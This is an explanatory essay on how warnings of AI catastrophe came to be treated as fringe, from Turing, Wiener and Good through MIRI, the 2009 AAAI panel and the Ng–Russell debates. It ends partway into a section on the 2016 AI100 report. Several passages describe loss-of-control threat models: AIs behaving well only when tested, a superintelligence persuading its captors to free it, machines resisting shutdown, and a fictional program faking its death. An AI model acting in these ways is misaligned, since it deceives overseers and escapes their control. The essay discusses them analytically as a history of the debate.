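# How warnings of AI catastrophe came to be treated as fringe speculation, and what that cost

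## What does it mean for a concern to be treated as fringe?

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, through misuse or through loss of human control. Its extreme form is existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Some writers and researchers have warned of these dangers for decades. For most of that time, many AI researchers, journalists and academics classed the warnings as science fiction, pseudoscience or transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. This became less common after 2022 but has not stopped.

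David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, was already worried about human extinction from AI when he arrived there in 2013 to study deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on which most current AI rests. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir of the years since, Krueger describes telling a table of labmates that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth". They looked at him as if he were crazy. He writes that virtually everyone he talked to about the risk in the early years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. Krueger later told Canadian members of parliament that extinction risk was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. These are one man's recollections, and he has campaigned on the issue ever since, so they are not enough on their own to show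 how the whole field treated it.

In September 2026 US senators were discussing the same claim on the record. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of its rival OpenAI with a letter that cited "the existential risks of AI". Senator Bernie Sanders had complained in April that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the subject, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. In September he invited colleagues to a private briefing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, and two other experts, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* before the event. Many politicians were unmoved. President Trump said he had no such concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new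 AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), and the Republican leaders of the House showed no urgency.

A concern is fringe when a field's recognised members treat it as outside serious discussion. Whether it is fringe therefore depends on which group is judging it. Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement on extinction risk in 2023, three years before Sanders found the Senate silent on the subject, so the claim gained a hearing among researchers well before it gained one in the Senate.

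### What the warnings claim

"AI could kill us all" compresses several claims, and people who accept one often reject another.

The misuse claim is that AI could give people who intend great harm the skill to cause it, for example by helping them build a biological weapon. Senator Ted Cruz had this in mind when he said he was working on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

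In the loss-of-control claim, the danger comes from the system's own goals. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task. Krueger argued in Canada that nobody fully understands how these systems work, because developers train them rather than design them part by part. Developers can only approximately instil the goals they want, and a superintelligence whose goals were slightly off might pursue them by taking resources that people need to survive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, put more weight on oversight in his testimony to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. He argued in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that companies are on course to hand AI research itself to AI systems, with about an even chance of doing so by the end of 2028. Humans would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs,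 dependent on the staff's own explanations. Systems that recognise a test can behave well during it, so the board might not learn of a problem in time.

Extinction is the worst outcome of either route, and estimates of its likelihood vary. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long expected a gradual and manageable transition, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Semafor, 2026) quotes him warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Krueger adds a slower possibility, in which institutions gradually replace people with AI until humans no longer take part in decisions.

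These distinctions matter when comparing 2013 with 2026. Krueger's labmates thought the idea that loss of control could end in extinction was crazy. Some of what reached the Senate concerned that risk, but some of it, including the bill Cruz described, concerned the more familiar threat of weapons.

### Boundary-work

Sociologists have a well-developed account of how a claim or a group ends up outside respectable science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists draw the line between science and non-science in public, setting aside the question of where it ought to run. Philosophers had looked for the feature that separates science from everything else, but no proposal had held up, including Karl Popper's that a scientific theory must be one that data could refute. People still draw the line routinely,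 as when universities teach chemistry but not alchemy, or the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but not psychics.

He called this activity boundary-work. Scientists attribute selected characteristics to science's methods, values or practitioners to build a social boundary that excludes some other activity. Jobs, grants, teaching posts and credibility go to the people inside the boundary.

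Gieryn identified three occasions on which professionals are likely to do this, and he gave a case for each. One is when they try to expand their authority into territory that another profession holds. John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England, faced two obstacles, the prestige of the Church and that of engineers. He described science as empirical and practically useful when he argued against the Church, but as theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he argued against the engineers, whose work had more practical use than his.

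Scientists also defend their autonomy by blaming outsiders for unwelcome results. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific communication because Soviet weapons makers were exploiting American research. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences answered that universities produce basic knowledge, and that the leaks came from equipment sales, espionage and other channels outside open science. But when the subject was funding, the same panel told legislators that basic research was essential to military technology.

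The remaining occasion is monopoly, in which members of a profession keep its authority and resources for themselves by declaring rivals to be outsiders, with labels such as "pseudo", "deviant" or "amateur". Monopoly bears most directly on warnings about AI, since some of the people who issued them claimed to be doing serious research on the same subject as the people who dismissed them. Gieryn thought the same rhetoric also divides disciplines and specialties within science, so a target need not be a complete outsider.

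None of this requires dishonesty, and Gieryn refused to accuse Tyndall or the others of bad faith, because science really is both practical and pure. A speaker who stresses one side for the occasion is choosing among true descriptions. But Gieryn insisted that speakers choose according to their professional interests.

### The phrenologists of Edinburgh

Gieryn's example of monopoly is the quarrel over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Franz Joseph Gall, an anatomist and physician, proposed that the brain is the organ of the mind, that each mental faculty has its own organ within the brain, and that the size of each organ measures the strength of its faculty. Phrenologists therefore claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. *The Greatest Discovery Ever Communicated to Mankind* (Davie, 2015) describes phrenology as "tremendously successful in its Victorian heyday",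 and the main work of its chief British promoter, George Combe, sold hundreds of thousands of copies. Many people considered Combe a legitimate scientist until at least 1820.

Edinburgh's anatomists said that Combe's religious and political ambitions spoiled his judgement. He did believe that phrenology could settle religious questions, and phrenologists attributed piety to the size of an organ of "veneration". Most men of science at the time wanted to avoid conflict with the Church.

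Critics also attacked Combe's methods. The philosopher William Hamilton tested his claim that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, and that Hamilton's measurements were therefore irrelevant.

Hamilton and Combe also disagreed about who should judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on it. Combe answered that the experts had made up their minds in advance, and he told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

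The anatomists won, and Gieryn lists the consequences for the phrenologists. The University of Edinburgh turned Combe down for its chair of Logic, and the Edinburgh School of Arts barred phrenologists from its lecture halls. The Royal Society of Edinburgh, the proper place for a scientific dispute, rarely took up their questions. Combe was not allowed to form a phrenological section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Meanwhile, physiological psychologists adopted some of Gall's ideas but still excluded Combe.

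Historians dispute how far social interests explain this outcome. *Phrenological Knowledge and the Social Structure of Early Nineteenth-Century Edinburgh* (Shapin, 1975) related the conflict to the structure of the city's society. *A critique of Shapin's social interpretation of the Edinburgh phrenology debate* (Cantor, 1975) accepted much of the history but rejected the claim that it explained the debate. The essay *Hamilton on Phrenology* gives a more personal reading. Hamilton beat Combe to the chair of Logic in 1836, and the essay treats the attacks on phrenology as a step in his career. All three readings must allow for the fact that Hamilton also had a measurement. A critic can gain from an exclusion and still have a good argument for it, so the gain alone does not show which of the two led to the exclusion.

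### How doubt travels

Gieryn suggests, more tentatively, that the anatomists had another motive, the fear that the Church might turn on other scientists if phrenologists provoked it. This is a fear of stigma by association, the loss of standing that people suffer because of a link to a discredited person, group or topic. A shared subject, funder or vocabulary may be enough of a link.

Credibility contagion is a broader term for the spread of doubt or trust from one source or topic to others linked with it. It is a convenient label rather than an established theory, and it has no agreed mechanism. The closest thing to a measurement comes from studies of how a journal's retraction of a paper affects neighbouring researchers. Trust would have spread this way, for example, if Hinton's signature on the 2023 statement made legislators more willing to listen to unknown researchers with the same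 message.

In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) quotes an anonymous senior House Democrat who said that people who arrive with "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker thought the claims were wrong and thought less of the people who made them, which is easy to mistake for stigma by association. It would become stigma by association if the lawmaker also took someone with a modest proposal for testing AI systems less seriously because the proposal sounded like something the first group would say.

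### Why exclusion says nothing about truth

Gieryn's theory describes how people draw a boundary, and it applies in much the same way whether the idea left outside is true or false. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn (1998) looked at disputes from phrenology to cold fusion and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from non-science, though this does not make phrenology a better account of the brain.

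Combe tried to use his exclusion as an argument for his views, comparing himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose truths the established experts had at first denied. The comparison fails because it includes only people who turned out to be right. Experts resisted both Galileo, who was right that the earth moves, and Combe, who was wrong about phrenology, so expert resistance doesn't show whether an idea is right.

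Deep learning is an example from within AI. Krueger first heard of it in 2009, in a five-minute talk by a professor who ended with the conventional wisdom that neural networks "don't work". When Krueger took it up a few years later, it was still, in his words, a "fringe topic" with a handful of research groups. It later took over the field. The case is milder than phrenology, since nobody expelled deep learning's supporters from their universities, but it shows recognised experts in AI misjudging a marginal idea within living memory.

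Expert dismissal of a warning can still count as some evidence against it if the experts have examined the question. How much it counts depends on their reasons, and calling a warning "science fiction" does not explain them. Likewise, the warnings are not true just because senators paid attention to them in 2026.

### Three explanations of neglect

A field may ignore a topic for twenty years for different reasons. Researchers may see the topic as disreputable because of the people and ideas linked with it. They may also think it is premature and should be left to a later generation, or they may have heard the arguments and judged them weak. Only the first reason is an effect of the association, because the other two would hold back a warning even if it came from the most respectable people.

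Krueger's memoir has examples of all three. The mockery suggests disrepute. The concern could also seem premature. Until he saw deep learning work, Krueger himself thought human-level AI was probably a century off, which is an ordinary reason to work on other things. As for weak arguments, he remembers Yoshua Bengio, then one of his supervisors and now a prominent advocate of action on extinction risk, objecting that whales have bigger brains than humans and are not superintelligent. Krueger thinks this is a poor objection, but it addresses the argument rather than the people associated with it.

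Many remarks fit more than one explanation. Bengio also said at the time that the concerns arose because "people read too much science fiction". He could have meant that the idea was embarrassing, that the technology was remote, or that people were relying on novels instead of reasoning. Even the fear for careers that Krueger described to the Canadian parliament is ambiguous, since a researcher can lose standing either by associating with disreputable people or by defending an argument that colleagues think is bad.

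To tell these explanations apart, we need cases where one factor changes and the others stay the same. If disrepute was the cause, the same argument should have been better received under a different name or from someone without the awkward connections. If the topic looked premature, interest should have risen as AI systems became more capable, regardless of who was giving the warning. If the arguments seemed weak, critics should have been able to say where they failed, and some should have changed their minds when a better version appeared. Such clean comparisons are rare. Famous people signed the 2023 statement within months of ChatGPT's release, so respectability and visible progress arrived almost together, and either could explain a rise in attention after that date.

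## Why did early warnings about AI look like fringe speculation?

Some of the most respected scientists of the mid-twentieth century warned in radio talks, a leading journal and an academic book series that machines might take control. By 2010, the people making much the same argument worked mostly at a small charity and on internet forums where members also discussed freezing the dead.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

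Alan Turing, whose work in the 1930s laid the foundations of computing, raised the danger of thinking machines in two BBC radio talks around 1951. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes one talk, in which Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He thought the danger remote "but not astronomically remote". In the other talk, he said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this, since Turing was fond of irony.

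Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His 1960 article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common reassurance that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. Wiener's counterexample was IBM's checkers program, which reviewed its past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

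Wiener thought that a machine could escape human control just by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer. By the time its operators understood what it was doing, the damage might be done. It would also pursue the goal they had given it, which might differ from the one they had in mind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wanted. A military machine trained on war games could win by the game's scoring even if that meant losing the country. Wiener wrote that people therefore had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

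I. J. Good had been a statistician under Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. His paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" appeared in 1965 in the series *Advances in Computers*. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, it grew out of talks at a University of California conference and a meeting of electrical engineers. The argument runs as follows:

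1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

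Good also explained why anyone would build an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make humans by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent, as Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*.

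Good's argument is weakest where it moves from better machines to an explosion. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but this assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least not much harder. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows down.

Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He had already written in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race". In 1998, in a short autobiography for a computing award, he wrote that he suspected "survival" in the 1965 sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. Nobody read the text aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it from Good's former assistant after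 Good died.

### A plot that readers already knew

Machine takeover was a literary theme long before scientists discussed it. In June 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. According to Taylor and Dorin, it was one of several he wrote there under the influence of Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Butler predicted that machines would gain supremacy over people, and recommended "war to the death" against them. He later used the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. Turing referred to the novel, and Wiener wrote that the catastrophe Butler predicted was coming nearer.

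Wiener drew on fables as well, because magic in fables takes wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. The story illustrates the danger of badly specified goals, but it also made Wiener's argument easier to criticize. Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not work by magic". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* records his main argument, that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Wiener could have accepted most of that, since his bottle factory has no will of its own and ruins its owner by following instructions.

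The public did not treat Wiener as a crank. Newspapers put his warning in headlines and presented him as a better-educated Butler, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*.

Good had a direct connection to science fiction. He advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the spaceship computer HAL 9000 kills most of the crew. *In Memoriam* (2009), an obituary from Virginia Tech, where he spent his later career, confirms this, as does his biography on the mathematics history site MacTutor. Accounts differ on whether he did the work before or after he moved to the United States in July 1967, and it is unclear what he contributed. The claim in an article from the Virginia Tech archives that HAL "presumably owed much" to him is a guess.

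Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, also consulted on the film, according to a *New Yorker* profile of Kubrick that Afflictor excerpts. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* notes that Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains HAL by saying that Minsky and Good had shown how to grow artificial brains. The film in turn influenced Anders Sandberg, who studied existential risk at Oxford and told Sloan Science and Film's *The Spark* that it had "hooked" him as a teenager.

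Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had published science fiction since the 1960s. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "singularity" for the point beyond which existing models of the future stop working.

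Vinge went further than Good on control. He argued that if people locked up a superintelligence that thought a million times faster than they did, it would have years of its own time to devise "helpful advice" that led them to set it free. Building strict rules into its mind would make it less capable than machines without such rules, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. He thought competition would also defeat laws against building it, because somebody else would build it first. Readers can check these arguments without relying on fiction, but nine of the thirty sources he lists are works of fiction, including two of his own. Another of the nine is a tale about computers that Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate in physics, published under a pseudonym.

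Later supporters openly acknowledged this ancestry. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, the charity mentioned above, compiled a timeline of the main ideas up to 1993 in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, published under his screen name (lukeprog, 2012). He credited fiction with having some of these ideas first, and four of the thirteen entries lead with a play, a novel or a novelette. One is *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which an intelligent program fakes its own death to gain power in secret.

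Early warnings about AI resembled fiction partly because of the argument itself, since any warning that people may lose control of their creations will sound like *Frankenstein*. Films added imagery that the argument doesn't need. HAL has a voice and something like a motive, but Wiener's factory and Good's intelligence explosion require neither. The imagery could still affect how people read the older texts. When the philosopher Jack Copeland edited Turing's writings in 2004, he called the vision of machines taking control "hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff". Turing had no link to transhumanist mailing lists, so in this case the familiar plot was enough to prompt the dismissal.

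### Claims that nobody could test

The second reason the warnings looked fringe was a real weakness in the argument. Good's claim was about a machine nobody knew how to build, so researchers could not run an experiment on an intelligence explosion in 1965 or in 2005. Wiener's narrower points were easier to check, since the checkers program already existed and had beaten its programmer.

In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but no one did. Vinge was more careful, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He added that a levelling-off of hardware progress in the early 2000s would count against his prediction. He gave specific dates because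 the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

Platt's complaint was fair. Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding shrank. Another slump came in the late 1980s, when the market collapsed for expert systems, which were programs that applied rules engineers had written by hand. Afterwards, many researchers preferred to say they worked on machine learning or pattern recognition rather than AI.

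Anyone warning about superintelligent machines first had to claim that such machines were possible, and probably that they were coming. By the 1990s, that claim had already embarrassed the field. Researchers who had spent a decade persuading funders that AI had modest, practical goals had little reason to welcome a prediction that the human era would end, even when it was meant as a warning.

Missed dates are a reason to distrust the people who set them and confident forecasts in general, but they give much less reason to doubt the claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be hard to control if it were built. Good separated the two questions in 1970, when he argued that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the consequences would be so large that it was not too soon to discuss safeguards. He hoped people would have discussed them thoroughly by 1980, and he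 proposed an association for the purpose.

### Institutions outside universities

No such association seems to have formed by Good's deadline. Transhumanists took up the subject in the 1990s, especially on the Extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991. The Extropians were a mainly American group that hoped to defeat ageing and death. According to Lukeprog, ideas from hundreds of the list's discussions reappeared in the public work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so outside researchers could not cite or criticise them.

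Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It first aimed to build superintelligence sooner, but turned to the dangers as he became convinced that such a machine would not be benevolent by default. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a website about reasoning that became the centre of the rationalist community. The institute published much of its research itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument and describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. In 2013 the institute dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

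The scholarship behind the early warnings could be uneven. I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. James Barrat complains that people who quote Good usually omit that condition. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* omits it too, even though the institute's work was about controlling such machines.

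Good's argument is neither better nor worse for appearing on a charity's website, but where the work appeared mattered to readers in a hurry. Outsiders take peer review and university posts as signs that somebody competent has checked a claim, and most of the institute's output had neither. The exclusion plausibly reinforced itself, with people who could get no hearing in universities working elsewhere and then losing credibility for it, but the early record does not show how often universities turned anyone away. The separation from universities was also incomplete. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in 2008 Oxford University Press published a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI as a global risk.

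### Unusual company

The people in these circles who discussed machine takeover also regularly discussed cryonics and mind uploading. Cryonics is the freezing of people after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them, and Yudkowsky promoted it on LessWrong. Mind uploading is the idea of copying a brain's structure into a computer so that the mind continues there. The economist Robin Hanson wrote about it in "If Uploads Come First", published in 1994 in the movement's magazine, *Extropy*. Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, also came from LessWrong, and hostile journalists later wrote about it often.

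The best-known voice was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor with a long record in speech and text recognition. His books *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) were mainly hopeful. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, with people merging with machines and living indefinitely. Many readers therefore associated the word "singularity" with a promise of eternal life, which invited comparisons with religion. Vinge's earlier essay had named physical extinction as one possible outcome and, a few pages later, described immortality and minds that people could copy and merge. Wang (2024) argues in *Contesting AI Safety* that this conflict between promised utopia and ruin still characterises the dominant vision of AI safety, and traces it to cybernetics and transhumanism.

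Some of these associated ideas were logically related to the argument about AI. Anyone who thinks a computer could have a mind has a reason to take uploading seriously, because both ideas assume that thought does not depend on living tissue. Cryonics has no such connection, since a person can think it hopeless and still accept every step of Good's reasoning. It appeared on the same forums only because of who happened to join them. Good had odd interests of his own, and his university made him a Distinguished Professor despite them. A 1979 interview with him in the magazine *Omni* covered precognition and extraterrestrials before ultraintelligent machines.

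The dates also limit how much ties to transhumanists can explain. Good was an established scientist with a paper in a respectable series when he asked for an association in 1970, twenty-one years before the Extropians had a mailing list. Little came of it, more likely because people doubted the technology or the argument itself than because transhumanists embarrassed them. Such embarrassment could have had an effect only from the 1990s, when the people making the case were no longer Turing's colleagues and critics could point to cryonics instead of answering Good.

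## How did AI researchers separate their field from the warnings?

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, commissioned a panel on the long-term effects of AI research on society. Its terms of reference mentioned Vernor Vinge's singularity and the intelligence explosion described by I. J. Good, who had proposed an association to discuss safeguards nearly forty years earlier. The panel's tasks included responding to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines.

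### The 2009 panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired the panel. AAAI lists 25 members, among them Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, who all later took part in disputes about AI risk. Vinge, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had all written on the subject, but none was a member.

Many of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genetic material. The chairs liked the association but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments in a fast-moving field, whereas AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

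In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. They associated these ideas with the general public, futurists and science-fiction writers. They also passed on a suggestion that researchers tell outsiders about the "low likelihood" of such outcomes and explain why scientists felt comfortable. They gave little of that explanation themselves, beyond remarks about slow progress, and the interim report is still the only one on AAAI's page about the panel.

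Some panel members still wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly and work out how likely each version was. Members also generally supported research on verifying how complex systems behave. They were more receptive to concerns about misuse. They knew of no case of criminals or hostile governments using AI to build more capable malware, but they recommended preparing for it before any evidence appeared.

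The panel's report best fits monopoly, one of three occasions on which Thomas Gieryn expected professionals to do boundary-work. In monopoly, a profession keeps its authority by treating rivals as outsiders. The chairs contrasted a "panel of experts" with "futurists and science-fiction authors", although Good was a statistician who had published his argument in a computing series. In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides from about five years later, Selman confirmed that the source of the warnings had mattered, recalling that they "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist.

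But the same slides are evidence for a simpler explanation. Many panel members seem to have thought the danger was remote, and decades of slow progress supported that view. Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years of trying. He added that the field had not predicted the success of deep learning. If the panel had objected only to the people giving the warnings, better machine perception would have made no difference.

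### Bostrom's book and Russell's credentials

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the argument much harder to ignore. A central claim is that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a machine of almost any ability could pursue almost any goal. A highly capable machine with a badly chosen goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with nearly any task. Bostrom said he was not claiming that such a machine was close.

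The press covered the book widely, and David Krueger, then a student in Montreal, recalls that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. He says they often dismissed it as "philosophy". Bostrom is a philosopher, so the label was accurate, but using it as a dismissal resembles expansion in Gieryn's account, where one profession claims authority over a subject that another already studies. It was reasonable to doubt that a philosopher could predict how real systems would learn, but a philosopher is well placed to address whether intelligence and goals can vary independently.

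That complaint did not apply to Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell raised the risk at a major AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, and wrote about it in the press in April 2014 with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. According to Krueger, deep learning researchers dismissed Russell as "GOFAI", short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. This label is an example of monopoly within a discipline, because it treats an eminent colleague as an outsider to the part of the field that matters.

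The deep learning researchers had recently been right about neural networks when most of the field was wrong, so they could fairly discount an older generation's predictions about them. But Russell's argument applies to any machine that pursues an objective its designers have specified wrongly, not only to those built with older methods. That includes machines trained by rewards, as many deep learning systems were.

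Supporters of the warnings noticed that critics kept changing which credentials counted. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent member of the rationalist community, complained that people had first attributed the concern to crackpots and then, once famous people shared it, said that no real experts did. He responded with a list of professors and senior industry scientists in AI who had made strong statements about superintelligence. Such a list can show that some experts were concerned, but not how common they were.

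### The argument in Montreal

Krueger's laboratory at the University of Montreal was one of the world's leading centres of deep learning. After the publicity about *Superintelligence*, Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, went on Radio Canada to play down the danger. He then sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list, with an article criticising an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk. Krueger remembers that around this time Bengio blamed the concerns on people reading too much science fiction.

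Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He thought the research priorities published with the letter were too mild, and suspected they had been toned down to win wider support. He also pointed to a warning, left out of the critical article, that a system choosing the best actions for a task would naturally avoid anything that stopped it from continuing, which could make it hard to switch off or repurpose. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

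Krueger suggests that deep learning's leaders resisted the warnings because their field, after years as the underdog, was just starting to succeed, and they did not want to consider that its success might be a bad thing. If he is right, Bengio's radio interview fits Gieryn's account of how scientists protect their autonomy by blaming a problem on something outside their work, in this case science fiction. But the motive is only Krueger's guess, and he was on the other side of the argument.

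The emails are harder to see as boundary-work. Gieryn was writing about how scientists present science to the public and to politicians, and this was a private argument among colleagues. Someone who thought the subject was beneath discussion would be unlikely to have written eleven replies to a master's student. Krueger also says that Bengio soon came to a milder view, that the concern was valid and a few people should study it, but that other problems were more pressing. That is a judgement about priorities, and Bengio held it for years before he changed his mind.

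### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known dismissal of the warnings in this period came from Andrew Ng, who had worked on AI at Stanford and Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, republished as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, but he did not see how to work on them productively yet.

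Ng contrasted "those of us shipping AI technology" with people such as Hawking and Elon Musk. This again resembles monopoly, but he also gave a technical reason. Translation systems had already processed far more English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that humans must learn very differently, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His observation about translation was correct at the time and was a fair reason to expect slow progress.

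Self-interest does not explain Ng's position well either. He repeatedly warned that AI would take people's jobs, and he would have had no reason to volunteer another harm if he had wanted to protect the industry from blame. He suggested that governments might have to pay people a basic income or pay them to study (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs. He also said in 2016 that he did not object to committees on killer robots but did not want to be on one, although seven years earlier he had sat on AAAI's panel, which had considered loss of control.

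Ng talked about software becoming evil or sentient, which was not what the more careful warnings said. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), written by two advocates of research on the risk, expected harm as a side effect of a machine's other goals, not from a machine waking up and wanting to kill people. Ng's comparison also overlooks the case for starting early. The article said human-level AI would probably take longer than AI scientists tended to predict, but it favored starting early because the research itself might take decades.

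The other weakness is that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger will arrive. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 article based on his book *Human Compatible*, Russell imagined astronomers finding an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. Russell also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies were spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison was planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

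This reply is effective against the claim that the problem was too distant to matter, but less so against Ng's other claim, that he did not know how to work on it productively. An astronomer who has found an asteroid knows its mass and path, but in 2015 nobody knew what a superintelligence would be built from.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, made a different objection, that AI systems would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell answered that nobody needs to build it in, because a machine cannot achieve any objective once it has been switched off. Both arguments were about how machines would behave, and neither depended on who had raised the subject first.

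### The AI100 report

In September 2016 a panel of 17 experts published the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford. Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* traced the project's roots to the 2009 study, and five of the 17 experts, including Etzioni and the chair, Peter Stone, had also served on the 2009 panel.

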